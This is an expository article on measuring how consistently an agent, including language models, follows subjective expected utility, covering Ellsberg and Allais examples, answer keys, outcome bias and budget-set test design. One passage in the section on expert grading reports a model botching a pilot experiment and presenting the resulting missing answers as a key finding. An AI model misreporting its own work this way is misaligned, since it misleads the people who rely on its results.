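# Measuring how closely an agent's choices follow subjective expected utility maximization without an answer key

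## What subjective expected utility requires of a set of choices

Subjective expected utility (SEU) theory describes how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. An agent that conforms to it acts as if it had one set of probabilities, expressing its beliefs, and one set of utilities, numbers for how much it values each possible outcome. From any set of options, it chooses an option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Economists use the theory to model behavior, and decision theorists use it as a standard of good choice. The agent is often a person, but *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) already allowed for families, corporations and nations, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) applies the standard to large language models that make or recommend choices.

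Subjective expected utility uses the agent's own probabilities and utilities, so an observer usually cannot say in advance which option the agent should choose. But the observer can check whether any single set of probabilities and utilities would produce all of the agent's choices. This check doesn't require an answer key or a record of outcomes.

### States, consequences and a small calculation

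Leonard Savage, a statistician, gave the theory its classic form in his 1954 book. He separated what the agent is unsure about from what the agent gets. A state is a way the world may turn out, and a consequence is what the agent gets in that state. An option (Savage's word is "act") assigns one consequence to each state.

One of his examples is a shopper looking at grapes in a grocery store. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, and those are the states. The shopper can buy nothing, or one, two or three pounds, and those are the options. Going home with two pounds of poor grapes is a consequence. From the look of the grapes the shopper gives the three qualities probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and values the consequences like this:

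| Option | Poor (1/4) | Fair (1/2) | Excellent (1/4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 1 pound | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Buy 2 pounds | −3 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Buy 3 pounds | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

The last column comes from multiplying each utility by the probability of its state and adding up. For one pound that is 1/4 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1. In general, if p(s) is the probability of state s and u the utility of the consequence that option f brings in that state,

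SEU(f) = sum over all states s of p(s) × u(f(s)).

The shopper should buy one pound. The unit and zero point of the utilities are arbitrary, so if the shopper doubled every number in the table, or added ten to each, the ranking of the four options would stay the same. If two options tied for the highest expected utility, either choice would be consistent with SEU.

### Why one choice proves little

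The theory doesn't require the shopper to hold those probabilities or to care that much about spoiled fruit. Even with the utilities in the table fixed, every row is the best choice under some set of beliefs. A shopper who is sure the grapes are poor should buy nothing, and one who is sure they are excellent should buy three pounds. One who thinks they are equally likely to be fair or excellent, and certainly not poor, should buy two pounds, for an expected utility of 2.5 against 2 for either one pound or three. Savage thought that even people with the same tastes and information might reasonably differ in this way, and he insisted that reasoning could not be counted on to bring them to agreement.

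An observer who sees someone leave the store with three pounds of grapes learns something about that person's beliefs and tastes, mixed together, but has no evidence of a mistake. The clear exception is when someone chooses a dominated option, which is one where some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For anyone who likes money, paying four dollars for a bag when the identical bag beside it costs three is a mistake, whatever their beliefs. Most interesting choices don't involve dominated options.

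Several choices together are harder to explain than a single choice, because the same probabilities and utilities must account for all of them. Savage compared his conditions to logic, which allows people many different beliefs but rules out holding certain beliefs together. In *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, Echenique (2019) gives a simple example of two consumer purchases, made at different prices, that no utility function can explain together, although a sensible buyer might make either one.

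### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, a 1961 paper by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, describes the best-known example for uncertainty. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the chooser does not know. The chooser can bet on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
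|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The chooser decides first between I and II, then between III and IV. Ellsberg had tried such questions on people informally, without a controlled experiment, and he reported that they very frequently preferred I to II and IV to III. I and IV appeal because their chances of winning are known, at 1/3 and 2/3, while the chances of II and III depend on the unknown mix. No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, because it favors bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones.

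To see that none can, write b for the chooser's probability of black. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − b. Since the utility scale is arbitrary, let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0. The expected utilities are

- bet I: 1/3
- bet II: b
- bet III: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b
- bet IV: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

Preferring I to II requires b < 1/3. Preferring IV to III requires 2/3 > 1 − b, which means b > 1/3, so no value of b is consistent with both preferences.

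Either preference alone is consistent with subjective expected utility. Someone who suspects that the urn is mostly yellow, and so sets b at 0.2, should take bet I, and someone who sets b at 0.5 should take bet IV. Unusual tastes cannot reconcile the two preferences. Ellsberg pointed out that choices in general reveal beliefs and tastes together, but all four bets here have the same two prizes, so the argument holds for anyone who would rather have $100 than nothing. It also holds if the chooser doubts the stated count of red balls, because the first preference implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse, whatever the actual count.

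The one exception is when b is exactly 1/3. Then I ties with II and III ties with IV, so an agent with that belief can choose I and IV without breaking any rule. The contradiction arises only if the agent strictly prefers the options it chose, and a record of its choices isn't quite enough to show that. Savage suggested adding a small bonus, paid in every state, to the option the agent passed over and seeing whether the agent switches, as an indifferent agent would. He admitted that this test is slightly circular, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus to this agent. He still preferred it to asking people to judge by introspection whether they had felt a preference.

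### Allais's lotteries

Ellsberg's urn is a case of uncertainty, in which the agent must supply at least some of the probabilities. Under risk the probabilities come with the problem and only the utilities are left free. One might expect that to make contradictions obvious enough to avoid, but the French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that trips many people. Savage laid it out as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

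| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because they would rather not risk a certain fortune. They also prefer 4 to 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in 4 is far bigger. Let $0 have utility 0, $2,500,000 have utility 1, and $500,000 have some utility x between them. Gamble 1 has expected utility x and gamble 2 has 0.10 + 0.89x, so the first preference requires x to be more than 10/11. Gamble 3 has expected utility 0.11x and gamble 4 has 0.10, so the second preference requires x to be less than 10/11. No value of x meets both requirements, so no assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both preferences.

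The two examples have the same structure. If the yellow column in Ellsberg's table is covered, bets III and IV are identical to bets I and II. If tickets 12 to 100 in Allais's table are covered, gambles 3 and 4 are identical to gambles 1 and 2. In each pair, both options pay the same amount in the covered column. That amount adds the same term to both expected utilities, so for an SEU maximizer it cannot affect which is higher. Savage called the idea behind this the sure-thing principle. There is disagreement about whether people who violate it have made a mistake, and the arithmetic does not settle the question.

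### What Savage proved

The calculations so far derive choices from probabilities and utilities. Savage's theorem instead derives probabilities and utilities from preferences among options, provided those preferences meet seven conditions. Among these are that the agent can rank all options without going in circles, that consequences two options share make no difference to the choice between them, and that the event on which the agent would rather stake a prize does not depend on the size of the prize. Another is that the agent can divide the possible states so finely that changing an option's consequence within any one piece would never overturn a definite preference. If the preferences meet all seven conditions, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities, representing the agent's beliefs, and one scale of utilities (up to the choice of zero and unit), representing its values, such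 that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

This strong conclusion requires preferences over every possible option. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes, defines these options as all the possible ways of attaching consequences to states. Savage's grape shopper has three states and ten consequences (no grapes, or one of three amounts in one of three qualities). That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 options, of which the store offers four. One of the others would give the shopper three pounds of excellent grapes if the grapes are poor. Even a full ranking of the thousand options would not be enough, because the condition about dividing states finely requires infinitely many states.

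The theorem needs all those comparisons to determine the numbers exactly. Suppose an agent's probability for some event is 0.77. An observer can narrow it down by offering the agent a choice between a bet on that event and a bet on another event with probability 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on, halving the remaining interval each time. In the MIT OpenCourseWare example, six answers place the probability between about 0.766 and 0.781. Determining that it is exactly 0.77 would take infinitely many answers.

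Any real record of choices is finite and covers only a small fraction of the possible options. Such a record can refute the claim that an agent maximizes SEU, as two definite preferences about Ellsberg's urn can, but it can't establish that all of Savage's conditions hold. Economists' tests for finite data, several of which Echenique surveys, check only whether at least one set of probabilities and utilities fits the recorded choices. If one fits, usually many do. For example, an agent who prefers II to I and IV to III in Ellsberg's urn could assign black any probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

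### Agreeing with an expert and agreeing with oneself

A more familiar way to grade decisions is with an answer key, a list of the correct choice in each problem drawn up by someone other than the agent. Helzner points out that choices can meet a consistency standard without matching the key, or match the key without meeting the standard. A few more urn examples illustrate both cases.

Suppose a supplier fills ten urns of Ellsberg's kind. An expert who believes that the supplier favors yellow writes a key for the choice between I and II, with "red" as the answer for all ten urns. Vera thinks the supplier favors black, and guesses that about 40 of the 60 unknown balls in each urn are black. For every urn, she bets on black over red (a chance of 4/9 against 3/9) and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (6/9 against 5/9). She scores zero out of ten on the key, yet one belief explains all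 twenty of her choices. Tom bets on red every time and scores ten out of ten, but he contradicts himself on every urn, because he takes "black or yellow" in the second pair, which the key does not cover, and in both pairs he would give up a dollar to keep his bet.

Extending the key to the second pair would not help much. The expert, who expects few black balls, would mark "red or yellow" as correct there. Tom would then score ten out of twenty and Vera would still score zero, even though only her choices are consistent with each other. Tom would lose his marks for disagreeing with the expert. However, the expert may know the supplier. If the urns are mostly yellow, Vera's choices are consistent but mistaken, and comparing them with each other will not reveal the mistake.

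Helzner calls this kind of assessment internal, meaning that it concerns agreement among the agent's choices, not what goes on inside the agent. Vera passes the check even if she never multiplied anything or had the number 40 in mind. A printed card listing her twenty choices would also pass. Tom could calculate carefully before every bet and still fail.

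## Choosing between an answer key, realized outcomes and internal consistency

Vera's bets are consistent with one another but may lose her money. Tom's bets match the expert's answer key but contradict each other. Someone choosing one of them to run the betting could ask an expert to mark their choices, or wait to see how much their bets pay. They could also mark only the choices where the theory gives the same answer for everybody, or check whether each person's choices are consistent with each other. The best method depends on whether people agree about the aim, how often similar decisions recur, and whether anyone can reliably say what the right choice was.

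### Asking an expert

An answer key written by experts works well when everyone agrees on what a good decision should achieve and the judges are reliable, meaning that a second qualified judge would mark the same choices as correct. Employers often grade work this way, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did so with language models in the fall of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which the group gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it expects from a human employee's work. A rubric plays the same role as an answer key because someone other than the agent decides what counts as good, though it isn't quite a list of correct choices.

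In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. They also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A grader who has run such experiments will recognize the mistake. Checking the write-up for internal consistency might not reveal it, because a write-up can be consistent with bad data.

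*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, met the employee standard in the November round. A model can lead on these cheaper tests and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

Epoch had an advantage that many assessors lack. The work was for Epoch, so Epoch's standard was the relevant one, and it hardly mattered whether another research group would have graded differently. Where nobody owns the standard in this way, the choice of judge can change the result. ZDNet Korea's *AI가 교사보다 공정한 채점자 될 수 있을까*, a February 2026 article, describes an experiment in which two science-education experts reviewed 648 evaluations of school science materials that language models had written. The researchers measured how far the experts agreed using Cohen's kappa, which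 corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached about 0.49 in earth science, 0.47 in life science and 0.29 in physical science. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.29 means they agreed on just under 65% of the items. In one third-grade lesson, pupils built balanced sculptures from everyday materials. One expert gave it the full three points for encouraging inquiry, and the other gave it one point because it seemed closer to an art activity. The experts disagreed about what a science lesson is for, so more careful grading would not have resolved the difference.

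Disagreement among experts also limits how well any agent can score. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on part of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Suppose two experts write keys for the same problems and differ on 29% of them. An agent can match at most one key on each of those problems, so its average score across the two keys cannot exceed 71% + 14.5% = 85.5%. The assessor can drop the disputed problems, but those may be the ones where good judgment matters most.

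Human grading is also expensive, and AI graders can't yet fully replace it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional did. Its developers tried using AI judges instead of people, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (July 2026). The AI judges ranked the new models in the right order, but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. A grader with errors this large can help someone choose between two agents, but not decide whether either is good enough to use.

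### Waiting for the results

Judging choices by their realized outcomes requires no panel of judges, but the results depend partly on luck. Suppose a bet pays $100 with probability 0.6 and loses $100 otherwise. The average gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = $20, so anyone who can afford to lose $100 now and then should take it. An assessor who judges one such bet by its result will still call this good choice bad 40% of the time, and will then prefer the person who turned it down.

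Repetition helps, but slowly. Single results have a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 − 400), or about $98. The average of n independent bets has a standard error (its typical distance from the true mean) of 98/√n dollars. By a common rule of thumb, an average reflects more than luck if it is at least two standard errors above zero. An average of $20 reaches that threshold when 2 × 98/√n = 20, which takes about 96 bets.

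With 96 bets, a good bettor still has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the actual average falls below $20 about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 194 bets. Comparing two bettors takes even more. If one picks bets that win 60% of the time and the other picks bets that win 55%, the expected gap between their averages reaches two standard errors only after 780 bets each.

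These figures assume that the bets are independent. A trader with 96 positions that all depend on the same interest-rate decision has something closer to one bet. The figures also assume that there are no rare, large losses. A strategy that earns $1 in 99% of rounds and loses $200 in the other 1% loses about a dollar per round on average, but it has a 38% chance of making a profit in every one of 96 rounds.

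Adding up results also requires a shared measure of success. Traders can use money, but patients may differ on how much pain an extra year of life is worth, so any total across them depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Another problem in many fields is that nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge decisions by their results even when they have everything they need to judge the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed this in experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).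 When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 higher on average.

A student might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out, so a bad result would be evidence of bad thinking. The bias also appeared when the patient made the decision, though it was smaller. A later experiment used gambles to leave less room for hidden knowledge. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and the students were to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined whether the gamble won and that he knew nothing they did not. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, even though the gamble was worth $240 on average in both cases. Outcomes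 that never happened also affected the ratings. When he took the $200, the students rated his decision at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people. Many of the original students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which was impossible here because each participant saw only one version. The gap was larger than in the original study, with physicians' decisions rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure.

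Baron and Hershey had asked eight students whether the result should count in judging a decision, and seven said no, which suggested that people break a rule they accept. The replication complicates that claim, because only 44 people in its larger sample said the result should not count. Those 44 still showed the bias, rating successes at 1.71 and failures at 0.96. Most participants thought the result should count, and for them the effect looks more like a different idea of what makes a decision good than a lapse.

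Results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably learn something about the decision from a disaster, which is one reason to investigate a space-shuttle accident. Results are also useful when similar decisions come up again, because people can learn the odds from them, and when decision makers have a motive to misrepresent what they knew. These reasons don't apply to a single choice in a test where the assessor wrote the problem and can see all the relevant information.

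Outcome bias can also affect an answer key written by experts. An assessor who builds a key from past cases should hide each case's outcome from the experts, who may otherwise mark lucky choices as correct.

### Keys that follow from theory

In some problems one option is right for almost anyone, so the assessor can write an answer key without consulting an expert or waiting for the outcome. Problems with a dominated option are the clearest case. Suppose ticket A pays $50 in rain and $20 in dry weather, while ticket B pays $40 in rain and $20 in dry weather. The assessor can mark A as correct without knowing how likely the agent thinks rain is, assuming only that the agent prefers more money to less.

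When a problem states the probabilities, the same idea covers more cases. A 60% chance of $100 is better than a 50% chance of $100 for anyone who wants $100, if both pay nothing otherwise.

A key like this can show from a single choice that an agent erred, provided the agent understood the problem. But it has no answer for most problems. None of Ellsberg's four bets dominates the bet paired with it, so a person with the usual preferences would pass a dominance test even though no single set of probabilities is consistent with those preferences.

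Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) tried to take theory-based marking much further with *STEER*, a benchmark that tests language models on "elements of rationality", such as ignoring sunk costs or choosing a dominant strategy in a game. They identified 64 elements and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one correct answer, for 49 of the elements. Two validators accepted 98.5% of the questions they spot-checked.

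Some of the answers do follow from the question. One item compares a job that pays $82,500 with a job that pays $75,000 plus a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus, and asks which maximizes expected salary. The second job is correct because it averages $85,000. But if the question had asked only which job to take, someone with $80,000 a year in fixed expenses could sensibly have chosen the first.

Another item leaves the aim open. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500. Drug Y has an equal chance of saving 1,000 or worsening 1,000. The question asks what to do "based solely on this information". If every patient saved counts as +1 and every patient harmed as −1, X averages +200 and Y averages 0. But suppose that someone thinks saving 1,000 people is nearly as good as saving 1,500, and that harming 500 is nearly as bad as harming 1,000. On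 a scale from 0 to 1, they might assign these utilities:

| Result | Utility | Chance with drug X | Chance with drug Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 saved | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1,000 saved | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 500 worsened | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1,000 worsened | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility | | 0.38 | 0.475 |

This person should choose Y. Their utilities may be odd, but expected utility theory doesn't rule them out.

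Where the axioms don't determine the answer, Raman and colleagues assume that utility rises linearly with money, which makes the ideal agent indifferent to risk. They say they chose this assumption because it is an easily understood reference point, not because they think it is right in every circumstance. Under this assumption, a cautious agent can lose marks for its caution even if its choices are perfectly consistent.

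Their results for 14 models, the strongest of them GPT-4 Turbo, are now mainly of historical interest, but one is relevant here. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on expected-utility questions varied a lot between subject areas and was worst for medical treatments. The researchers concluded that its answers there had just become noisier, because they found no consistent tendency to avoid or seek risk. Steady risk aversion could also have lowered its accuracy, so they had to look at how the wrong answers related to each other, not just count the correct ones.

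### Helzner's two arguments against keys

Helzner argues for internal consistency using an insurance task in which an agent decides which claims to forward. He first argues that no ready-made answer key exists for such a task. To build one, he would have to ask experts what they would choose in every problem, which is costly, and the key would depend on which experts he asked. He concludes that he could not produce a credible key. He also argues against making a key from results, because the result of a choice usually depends on events the agent does not control, and a score based on results ignores what the agent knew and wanted when it chose.

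The first argument is persuasive for his insurance task. It is much weaker where the standard is the assessor's own, as it was for Epoch, because the assessor then intends the key to depend on particular judges. It does not apply to a dominance key, which requires no judges. Checking consistency is also demanding, because the assessor needs many choices from the same agent and, for a graded score, a statistical model. Helzner acknowledges that the score then depends on that model's assumptions.

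The second argument is decisive against judging a single decision by its realized outcome, but it doesn't affect an expert key written by people who never saw the results. The part about luck gets weaker as independent decisions accumulate. Helzner accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the agent has proper incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities. Repetition doesn't remove the need for that information. A claims handler with incomplete files will do worse than an equally sensible one with complete files, even over thousands of claims.

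Helzner's objection is sound for judging decisions but much weaker for deciding whom to rely on. If an insurer wants to know which handler reasons better, the difference in their files makes the comparison unfair. A customer choosing between two firms may not care about that difference, because the bad files are part of what the customer would be paying for.

In many problems, reasonable agents can want different things, or nobody can supply a credible answer key. Internal consistency is then the best check available. The agent's beliefs and values must stay fairly stable while it makes the choices, since otherwise a change of mind looks like a contradiction. The assessor must also name the standard of consistency. Helzner uses SEU without claiming that it is the uniquely correct theory of rational choice, so his measure is informative only to people who accept SEU as a benchmark. Whether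 consistent choosers also tend to be more accurate or richer is a separate empirical question.

### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists use the related terms "correspondence" and "coherence". Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, traces their use in research on judgment to Kenneth Hammond. Correspondence is the accuracy of a judgment about the world, however the person arrived at it. Coherence is the internal consistency of a person's judgments, whether or not they are accurate. Hammond argued that the choice of criterion affects how competent people look. Researchers who test coherence often find people irrational, while those who test correspondence often find them well adapted to their surroundings.

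The distinction between coherence and correspondence has practical uses. According to Dunwoody's introduction, Thomas Tape argued that many medical treatments survive because they make theoretical sense, despite evidence that they don't work. In another paper in the same issue, Kathleen Mosier writes that pilots in modern cockpits achieve correspondence mainly through coherence.

Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, objects that researchers use "coherence" and "correspondence" so broadly that their meanings are now unclear. Some use "coherence" for agreement with any formal model, such as Bayes' theorem, and not just for agreement among one person's judgments. Some use "correspondence" for speed, economy of effort or evolutionary fitness as well as accuracy. This broader use also makes it unclear whether correspondence applies to preferences. Unlike a belief, a preference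 for tea over coffee cannot be true or false, but it can still be judged by correspondence if that includes fitness.

The complaint about coherence matters when choosing a method of assessment because the word covers two procedures that can give opposite results. In the passage that Dunwoody quotes, Hammond's description of coherence includes comparing a person's answer with a statistical model's answer and declaring it right or wrong, which is marking against a theory-based key. The other procedure is a check of internal consistency. Someone who picks drug Y because of the utilities in the table above could pass that check, but would fail the comparison if the model simply added up patients saved and subtracted patients harmed.

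Polonioli would drop Hammond's terms and ask instead whether an agent follows the relevant norm and whether it achieves its goal. These questions are clearer, although he admits that they aren't exhaustive and that "goal" needs a sharper definition. An expert key fits neither question neatly, since an expert may mark a choice correct either because it follows a rule or because it usually works. The second question also reintroduces the problem of luck, since someone who was right to take the $100 bet can still lose it and fail to achieve their goal.

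### Five cases

Forecasting is the clearest case for using realized outcomes, because a forecast states a belief and doesn't depend on the forecaster's tastes. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.7 will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who always says 0.9 will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For events that are years away, an assessor can check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known. A forecaster who gives a party a 60% chance of winning the next election and a 70% chance of winning the next two in a row has made a mistake, because the party can't win both without winning the first.

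When an AI agent shops for someone, its purchases could be perfectly consistent with each other and still reflect tastes that are not the customer's, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in the other cases. The assessor therefore has to compare the agent's choices with choices the customer has made, and ask whether one set of utilities could explain both. The customer's choices are in effect a small expert key, since nobody else is an expert on the customer's tastes.

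| Case | Main check | Why it fits | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | Expert key | The aims are widely shared and trained judges exist, but nobody sees how a patient would have done under the other choice | Hide results from the judges, and report the cases on which they split |
| Trading | Realized outcomes | Money is a common measure and decisions recur | Count independent bets, not trades, and look for exposure to rare large losses |
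| Claims handling | Internal consistency | Experts may differ, and the truth about many claims never comes out | Use a key for claims that the insurer's written rules clearly settle |
| Personal shopping by an AI agent | Consistency with the customer's own choices | Only the customer's tastes count | Use a dominance key, for instance for paying more for an identical item on identical terms |
| Forecasting | Realized outcomes, scored for accuracy | Beliefs can be right or wrong, and tastes don't matter | Check that forecasts fit together while the events are still open |

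## Designing choice problems that can expose inconsistency

A test of whether an agent maximizes subjective expected utility needs problems that an inconsistent agent could fail, and many sets of problems don't meet this requirement. For example, if one question offers a bet on rain and the next offers a bet on a football match with different prizes, any pair of answers fits some set of probabilities and utilities. A test's power, which is its chance of detecting an agent that doesn't meet the standard, depends heavily on decisions the designer makes before anyone answers a question.

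### Menus or budget sets

A menu offers a few separate options. In each of Helzner's insurance problems, for example, a model chooses which of two, three or four claims to forward. A budget set contains every portfolio the agent can afford at given prices. For example, the agent might divide its money between a security that pays one token if it rains and another that pays one token if it stays dry. A choice from a budget set carries more information because it ranks the chosen portfolio at least as high as everything else the agent could have bought, while a choice from a menu of three ranks one option against only two others.

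Menus are closer to most real decisions, and a designer can use them to test a single rule. In Ellsberg's urn, two of the four possible pairs of answers (I with IV, and II with III) are inconsistent with any single probability of drawing black. If we ignore ties, an agent that answers at random will contradict itself on about half of such urns.

Budget sets test consistency more strongly with three securities than with two. When there are only two, any inconsistent set of choices includes a pair that contradict each other directly. A third security also allows longer cycles, in which an agent ranks A over B, B over C and C over A without any two choices contradicting each other directly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 random budgets over three securities.

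Turning a budget set into a multiple-choice question can lower a model's consistency score. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to divide 100 points between two accounts, first freely and then by picking one of 21 listed splits. They measured consistency with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which has a maximum of 1. When the accounts were risky, the list lowered the average from 0.953 to 0.853 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.980 to 0.902 for Qwen2.5 7B. The larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1 in both formats, so rounding to the nearest listed split can't explain the drop.

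*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models increasingly favor earlier options as a list grows, even when the correct answers are spread evenly. Irrelevant options can also affect choices from short menus. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, then added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both. This changed the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other in every model. Two to four options is a sensible range, and agents under comparison should face the same mix of menu sizes.

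### Known and unknown probabilities

If a problem states all the probabilities, differences in belief cannot explain contradictory choices. Problems that leave some probabilities unknown also test whether the agent's choices imply one stable set of beliefs. A good design includes both kinds of problem. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analyze, one of three states had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. They compare it with an otherwise identical experiment in which all three probabilities were known.

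The problems also have to push on the same belief from both sides. Here are two choices with a budget of 11 tokens each, using numbers that fit a pattern Dembo and colleagues describe:

| | State 1 (unknown) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First budget: price | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First budget: units bought | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second budget: price | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second budget: units bought | 1 | 3 | 2 |

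In the first budget, the agent could have bought three units for state 1 and two for state 2, and saved a token. Rejecting that option makes sense only if the agent thinks state 1 has a probability below 1/3. By the same reasoning, the second choice makes sense only if it thinks state 3 has a probability below 1/3. The two probabilities can't both be below 1/3, because they add up to 2/3.

Yet each portfolio would have cost 13 tokens in the other problem, which was over budget. The choices therefore satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which requires only that some increasing utility function over whole portfolios explain them. A designer who tested only GARP would miss this agent's violation of subjective expected utility.

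### Why the same consequences should recur

The usual answers to Allais's two problems contradict each other only because the same three prizes appear in both. Suppose the second problem offered a boat instead of $500,000 and a house instead of $2,500,000. The usual answers would then imply that $500,000 is worth more than 10/11 as much as $2,500,000 and that a boat is worth less than 10/11 as much as a house, and these two views are consistent.

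Helzner builds each task on a short fixed list of consequences. The consequences in the urn task are payouts of $0, $1, $2 and $3. Those in the insurance task are whether neither, one or both of two investigators agree that the claim deserves investigation. He sets the worst consequence at utility 0 and the best at 1, so a utility gap of 0.1 is the same size in every problem within a task. If some problems had prizes up to $3 and others up to $3,000, each on its own scale, a single score would mix two units. For the same reason, an agent's scores on the two tasks are not comparable. A designer who also wants to recover the agent's utilities needs lotteries that vary the chances of the middle consequences.

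### Budgets that cross

Suppose an agent gets x tokens if it rains and y tokens if it doesn't. In one problem, the agent can choose any portfolio (x, y) on the line 2x + y = 12, and in another, any on the line x + 2y = 12. The lines cross at (4, 4).

Suppose the agent picks (5, 2) on the first line and (2, 5) on the second. At the first prices, (2, 5) costs 2 × 2 + 5 = 9, so the agent turned it down with three tokens to spare. At the second prices, (5, 2) also costs 9, and the agent turned it down. No utility function that rises with money can explain both choices.

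The agent contradicts itself only when each choice lies inside the other budget. This requires x to be between 4 and 6 on the first line and y to be between 4 and 6 on the second, each a third of the range from 0 to 6. An agent with no preferences that picks a point uniformly at random on each line therefore contradicts itself with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and passes with probability 8/9.

If the second line were 2x + y = 16, the lines would never cross and the test could not detect any inconsistency. Every portfolio on the smaller budget line would be affordable under the larger budget, but no portfolio on the larger budget line would be affordable under the smaller one.

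Using more budgets makes a random chooser easier to detect. Ten separate pairs of budgets like the first would catch one 1 − (8/9)^10 = 69% of the time, and twenty pairs just over 90%. Budgets that all cross one another can reach the same detection rate with fewer problems, because the test can compare each choice with all the others. Those comparisons share choices, so the detection rate is easier to estimate by simulation than to calculate with a formula.

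Round prices can cause a smaller problem, a GARP violation that doesn't lower the CCEI. Suppose the agent picks (4, 4) on the first line and (2, 5) on the second. These choices violate GARP, but (4, 4) lies exactly on the second line, so even the tiniest cut to the budgets removes the contradiction, and the CCEI is still 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability one, provided that the agent always spends its whole budget and chooses each portfolio using only that problem's prices and income.

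### Simulating random choosers before collecting data

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced the standard way to measure power, which is to ask how often purely random choices would fail. It needs no data from real agents, so a designer can run it first:

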